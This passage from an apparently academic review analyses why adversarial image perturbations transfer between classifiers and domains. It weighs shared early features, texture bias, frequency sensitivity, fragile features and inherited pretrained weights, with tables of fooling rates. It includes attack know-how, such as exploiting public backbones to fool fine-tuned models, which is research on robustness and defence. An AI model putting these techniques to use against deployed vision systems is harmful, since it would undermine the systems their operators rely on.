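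Software can easily recognise the generators' patterns. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to identify which of 24 attacks had produced an image. The network was right about 60% of the time overall but made no mistakes on images from generators. The target model's labels can also reveal the attack, because nearly all of the relativistic generator's images were labelled "harp". A defender could look for such patterns, but the test included no clean images, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

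## Why would a perturbation transfer across domains at all?

There are at least six possible explanations, and several could be true at once. Two networks may detect the same simple features, rely on texture, or react strongly to the same spatial frequencies. Their training data may contain similar patterns that help with classification but are easy to disturb. The target may have started from the surrogate's weights, or any regular pattern may easily disrupt it. The evidence is strongest for similar early features and inherited weights, but neither explains every result.

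### Similar early features

Yosinski and colleagues noticed in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) that image networks tend to learn the same kind of first layer, made of striped edge detectors and blobs of colour. The last layer has to be specific to the network's classes, so the features must change from general to specific somewhere in between.

To find out where, they split ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and trained an eight-layer network on one set. They copied its first n layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other set. If the new network does as well as the old one, the copied layers are general. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) cautions that accuracy can also drop for other reasons, so the method needs controls. The early layers were general, and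 the later ones were more specific to the labels. But *Neural Dataset Generality* (2016) points out that both sets contain natural photographs, so the experiment can't show that the features also suit X-rays or printed digits.

Shared features can explain transfer. Suppose the target's early features are a linear mixture of the surrogate's, F_t(x) = A·F_s(x). A perturbation that changes the surrogate's features by Δ then changes the target's by AΔ. Even if the two networks order their features differently, the target's features still change unless AΔ = 0.

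*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proves a related result for two networks that compute the same function with differently oriented features, w·φ(x) and (Qw)·(Qφ(x)), where Q is a rotation. Any change to the pixels changes both outputs equally. A change δ added to the features shifts the first output by w·δ and the second by (Qw)·δ. If δ points along w, the second shift is cos θ times the first, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. With 1,000 features and a random rotation, cos θ typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, so the change barely transfers. Pixel perturbations can therefore transfer even when the internal features don't line up. Networks from different domains don't compute the same function, though, so the result applies to them only to the extent that their early layers respond similarly to pixels.

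The success of attacks on middle layers fits this explanation. The weak results on house numbers don't, because a digit classifier also needs edges.

### Texture

Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks are biased towards texture. Such a network might label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Generators cover the image with repeating patterns, which amount to a new texture. Many of the resulting labels are for things with regular patterns, such as jigsaw puzzles and shower curtains.

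Naseer and colleagues note in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* that chest X-rays have little texture. X-rays were worse training images for the generator than paintings or comics, as the texture explanation predicts. But this could also be because X-rays lack colour and everyday objects, or because the generator had far fewer of them to train on.

The self-supervised surrogates of Wu and colleagues allow a more direct comparison, because MAE relies more on local texture and DINO more on overall shape. The table gives average fooling rates (%) on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 10.

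| Surrogate | Six convolutional targets | Five transformers |
|---|---|---|
| DINO (shape) | 78.8 | 45.9 |
| MAE (texture) | 83.4 | 48.1 |
| Both | 91.7 | 63.6 |

MAE's lead is only 2 to 5 points, much smaller than we would expect if texture were the main reason for transfer. On another target, a network with neither convolutions nor attention, DINO did better, with 78.8% to MAE's 56.6%. Using both surrogates works best, which may mean that shape and texture complement each other or only that two surrogates are better than one. All the targets were ImageNet models, so the comparison doesn't show whether texture matters more when the domain changes.

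### Frequency

Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Each wave is a set of light and dark stripes with its own direction, spacing and strength. In an image of N by N pixels, a wave has the form

cos(2π(ux + vy)/N + φ),

where u and v count the cycles across and down the image, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. Low frequencies carry smooth shading and overall layout, and high ones carry fine texture. The striped universal perturbation that broke a detector in Li, Bai and colleagues' tests is constant along each column, so it consists entirely of waves with v = 0.

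Convolution treats each frequency separately, so filtering a wave changes its strength but not its frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato used this fact in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) to analyse a stack of convolutional layers with no activation functions or downsampling, in which the image's edges wrap around. The most damaging perturbation for such a stack is a single wave, with its strength adjusted for each colour channel.

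For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1), applied to a row of pixels, gives responses of size 4 for the alternating pattern +1, −1, +1, −1 and a typical response of √6, or about 2.4, for random values of +1 and −1. After three such filters in sequence, the responses are 64 and about 30. The alternating pattern's response is 1.6 times that of the random values after one filter and 2.1 times after three, although both change every pixel by the same amount.

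Real networks have activation functions and usually downsampling, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Tsuzuku and Sato still expect some waves to strongly disturb the internal features of these networks. If convolutional networks trained on different images amplify similar frequencies, one pattern could disrupt many of them.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) measured networks' errors on images after adding waves of a single frequency. Ordinary networks were sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made networks more robust at high frequencies but more sensitive at the lowest ones. That would explain why blurring the output of the generator trained on paintings made the attack stronger against adversarially trained networks but weaker against ordinary ones.

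It is less clear that particular frequencies matter for crossing domains. FACL-Attack assumes that middle frequencies are the most similar across domains. During training, it randomises low and high frequencies and pushes apart the middle-frequency features of clean and perturbed images. On images of birds, cars and aircraft, it did better than plain BIA (the ImageNet-trained attack on middle-layer features), but no better than BIA with random normalisation, which doesn't select frequencies.

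### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that datasets contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They relabelled adversarial images with the wrong classes the perturbations had aimed for, then trained new networks on them. The images looked mislabelled to people, yet the networks classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. Two networks trained on the same data would both learn these patterns, so an attack on one would often work on the other.

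This explanation is incomplete when the datasets differ. A pattern that predicts "goldfinch" in ImageNet has no matching label in a collection of aircraft. For a perturbation to transfer, the same kind of pattern would have to be useful in both datasets, even if it predicts different classes in each.

One result suggests that features learned on ImageNet can be useful for a very different task and also extremely fragile. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) froze an ImageNet network and trained only a new last layer to recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet. The network classified 59.6% of images correctly, where guessing gives about 4%, but none after a tiny perturbation. The attacker had full access to the network, however, so this isn't evidence that perturbations transfer.

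Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, suggest how such fragility could arise inside a network. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features can't all be at right angles. If five features are stored as evenly spaced arrows in a plane, for example, a reading of one feature also picks up 0.31 of each neighbour and −0.81 of each of the other two. An attacker who changes each of the other four features by 0.1, choosing the worst signs, shifts the reading by 0.22 even though the feature itself hasn't changed. With five dimensions, the arrows could all be at right angles, and the reading wouldn't shift.

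In synthetic tests with a controlled amount of overlap, this interference was enough to make networks vulnerable. Models trained on similar data also developed similar interference, which would explain transfer between them. If so, transfer should weaken as the datasets become less similar.

*As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) reports results that fit the explanation that models trained on similar data learn shared features. Perturbations made on public foundation models misled other models on four tasks, even when the image encoders had different architectures, and often caused mistakes with similar meanings across tasks. The paper attributes this to the common practice of pretraining on captioned images.

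Results from hardened surrogates are difficult to reconcile with this explanation. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fragile patterns, so if networks mainly shared those patterns, perturbations made on a hardened network should transfer worse. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that they transfer better. It also estimated how much each pixel contributed to the networks' answers. Hardened networks used more meaningful parts of the image, while ordinary ones focused on small areas, which may make an attack specific to one network. Networks may therefore share sturdier features more widely than fragile ones.

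### Inherited weights

Many targets that seem unrelated to the surrogate were pretrained on ImageNet. In the clearest case, the developer fine-tuned the target from the surrogate itself, which *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) treats as a special kind of cross-domain transfer. More often, the two networks only share an earlier pretrained network or its training data.

Zhang, Sang and colleagues compared ResNet-18 classifiers trained from scratch with ones fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. The table gives accuracy (%) under attacks with full access to the classifier and a budget of 0.5, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale. Each cell lists the classifier trained from scratch first and the fine-tuned one second.

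| Dataset | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 / 89.8 | 40.2 / 15.7 | 5.6 / 1.0 |
| Flowers | 61.3 / 92.0 | 56.0 / 27.9 | 3.5 / 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 / 95.5 | 57.3 / 1.3 | 18.6 / 0.4 |
| Letters | 100 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 2.9 | 99.7 / 0.0 |

The fine-tuned classifiers were more fragile under PGD than those trained from scratch on all seven datasets in the study. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, removed most of the difference on pets and reversed it on flowers, so the classifiers trained from scratch had seemed more robust partly because PGD was a weak attack. But on CIFAR-10 and letters, the fine-tuned classifiers were clearly more fragile under both attacks.

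Zhang, Sang and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from ImageNet by making a universal perturbation on the original ImageNet network and adding it to images from the other datasets. The perturbation clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned classifiers but barely affected those trained from scratch. On the letter dataset, a perturbation made on the finished fine-tuned classifier also worked from the start of fine-tuning, before the network had learned much about letters.

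In most cases, the fine-tuned network's features were more similar to the ImageNet network's features than to those of a network trained from scratch on the same task. The fine-tuned and from-scratch networks were relatively more alike in their early layers, as one would expect if early features are general.

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied inheritance on a larger scale. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones pretrained without labels, then attacked each classifier using only its original backbone. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features. It was nearly as successful as an attack with full access to the classifier, and knowing the backbone's weights was at least as useful as knowing everything about the classifier's training except the classifier's weights.

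Arakelyan and colleagues also made perturbations on surrogate classifiers built from the same backbone as the target. These worked well if the target's developer had trained only the last layers, and much less well if the developer had retrained the whole network. The researchers didn't test surrogates with unrelated backbones, so their results show how useful a shared backbone is but not how much transfer would remain without one.

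### Targets that any regular pattern can upset

Some transfer may not require the two networks to have anything in common. HIT's circles, drawn without using a network, caused about half as many errors on birds, cars and aircraft as the best version of BIA.

Studies that shuffle a perturbation's pixels, such as those by Xie et al. and Bortsova et al., don't rule this out, because shuffling also destroys any regularity. A better control is a regular pattern of the same size that doesn't depend on the surrogate, such as circles or random stripes.

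### Experiments that separate the explanations

Transfer doesn't require the target to inherit the source model's weights. The ImageNet-based attacks CDTA and I2V fooled bird and video classifiers that had never used ImageNet weights. This seems to conflict with the universal perturbation that barely affected classifiers trained from scratch, but the likeliest reason for the difference is strength. CDTA and I2V optimise each image or frame separately with a budget of 16, while Zhang, Sang and colleagues used one fixed pattern and kept to budgets of 0.5 to 2 in their other attacks. Weak perturbations may depend on details that only related networks share, while strong ones can exploit features that separately trained networks have in common.

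Mamede and colleagues pretrained half of their deepfake detectors on ImageNet and half on face recognition, and found that attacks transferred better between detectors with the same kind of pretraining. With AutoAttack, the average success rate was 12% when surrogate and target had the same kind of pretraining and 2% to 3% when they didn't. With an attack that also had to survive small rotations and shifts, the rates were 27% to 33% and 6% to 12%. The advantage remained after they accounted for backbone and training data. Fragile targets alone wouldn't explain it, because a fragile target would be equally vulnerable whichever surrogate the attacker used. None of the detectors was trained from scratch, so the study doesn't show how a target without pretraining would compare.

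Changing the source domain tests whether the surrogate's training data matter. Zhang and colleagues trained BIA generators on bird photographs as well as on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy under attack (%) for the version with random normalisation at a budget of 10.

| Source of the attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 74.3 | 77.6 | 96.0 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 53.6 | 69.8 | 88.0 |
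| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 61.2 | 32.8 | 68.0 | 85.8 |

The ImageNet attack was far stronger than the bird attack on the two CIFAR datasets, but only slightly stronger on STL-10 and SVHN. Most of the limited damage on those two may therefore come from patterns that, whatever their source, would disrupt these classifiers. The STL-10 result is surprising because that dataset's labelled photographs come from ImageNet. Similar images evidently don't guarantee strong transfer. The comparison is imperfect because the ImageNet generator also had far more training images and a deeper surrogate.

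Changing the surrogate architecture shows whether a target is robust or just different from the surrogate. The relativistic generator fooled transformers three times as often with a transformer surrogate as with VGG-19. *Defense That Attacks* also finds strong transfer between closely related models, such as a tiny and a medium-sized vision transformer, and attributes it to their similar feature extractors.

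### House numbers, transformers and targeted attacks

The table shows how well each explanation accounts for three common failures.

| Explanation | Attacks barely affect house-number classifiers | Attacks made on convolutional networks often fail on transformers | Targeted attacks rarely transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar early features | Poorly: digits have edges too | Partly: transformers process patches, so their features may differ | Well: damaged edges don't point to a class |
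| Texture | Well: strokes define a digit | Partly, if transformers rely less on texture | Well: one texture leads to a few "sink classes" |
| Frequency | Poorly: CIFAR-10 images are equally small but suffer more | Partly: the proof covers only convolutions | Well: a wave doesn't represent the requested class |
| Useful but fragile features | Well: photographs and digits share few of them | Poorly: both kinds of network learned from ImageNet | Partly: only when the datasets differ |
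| Inherited weights | Partly: the CIFAR-100 target probably wasn't fine-tuned from ImageNet either, but suffers badly | Poorly: most of the failures are between ImageNet models | Partly: fine-tuning replaces the last layer |
| Easily upset targets | Only by assuming that this target is sturdy | Poorly: a better surrogate helps a lot | Well: the errors have no direction |

The letters experiment supports the texture explanation for house numbers. The universal perturbation for the classifier trained from scratch contained visible edges of letters, while the one for the fine-tuned classifier looked like noise. A network trained only on characters may depend on strokes, which a generator trained on photographs is unlikely to produce.

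Targeted attacks are less useful for choosing between the explanations, because nearly all the explanations predict that such attacks will fail when the datasets differ. The attacks that succeed are more informative. CD-MTA, the targeted attack guided by an example picture, produced the requested bird species far more often than chance, which wouldn't happen if the target models were merely easy to disrupt. Some of the features that distinguish one species from another must be similar enough in the ImageNet surrogate and the bird classifier for an attacker to push both models' features in the same direction.
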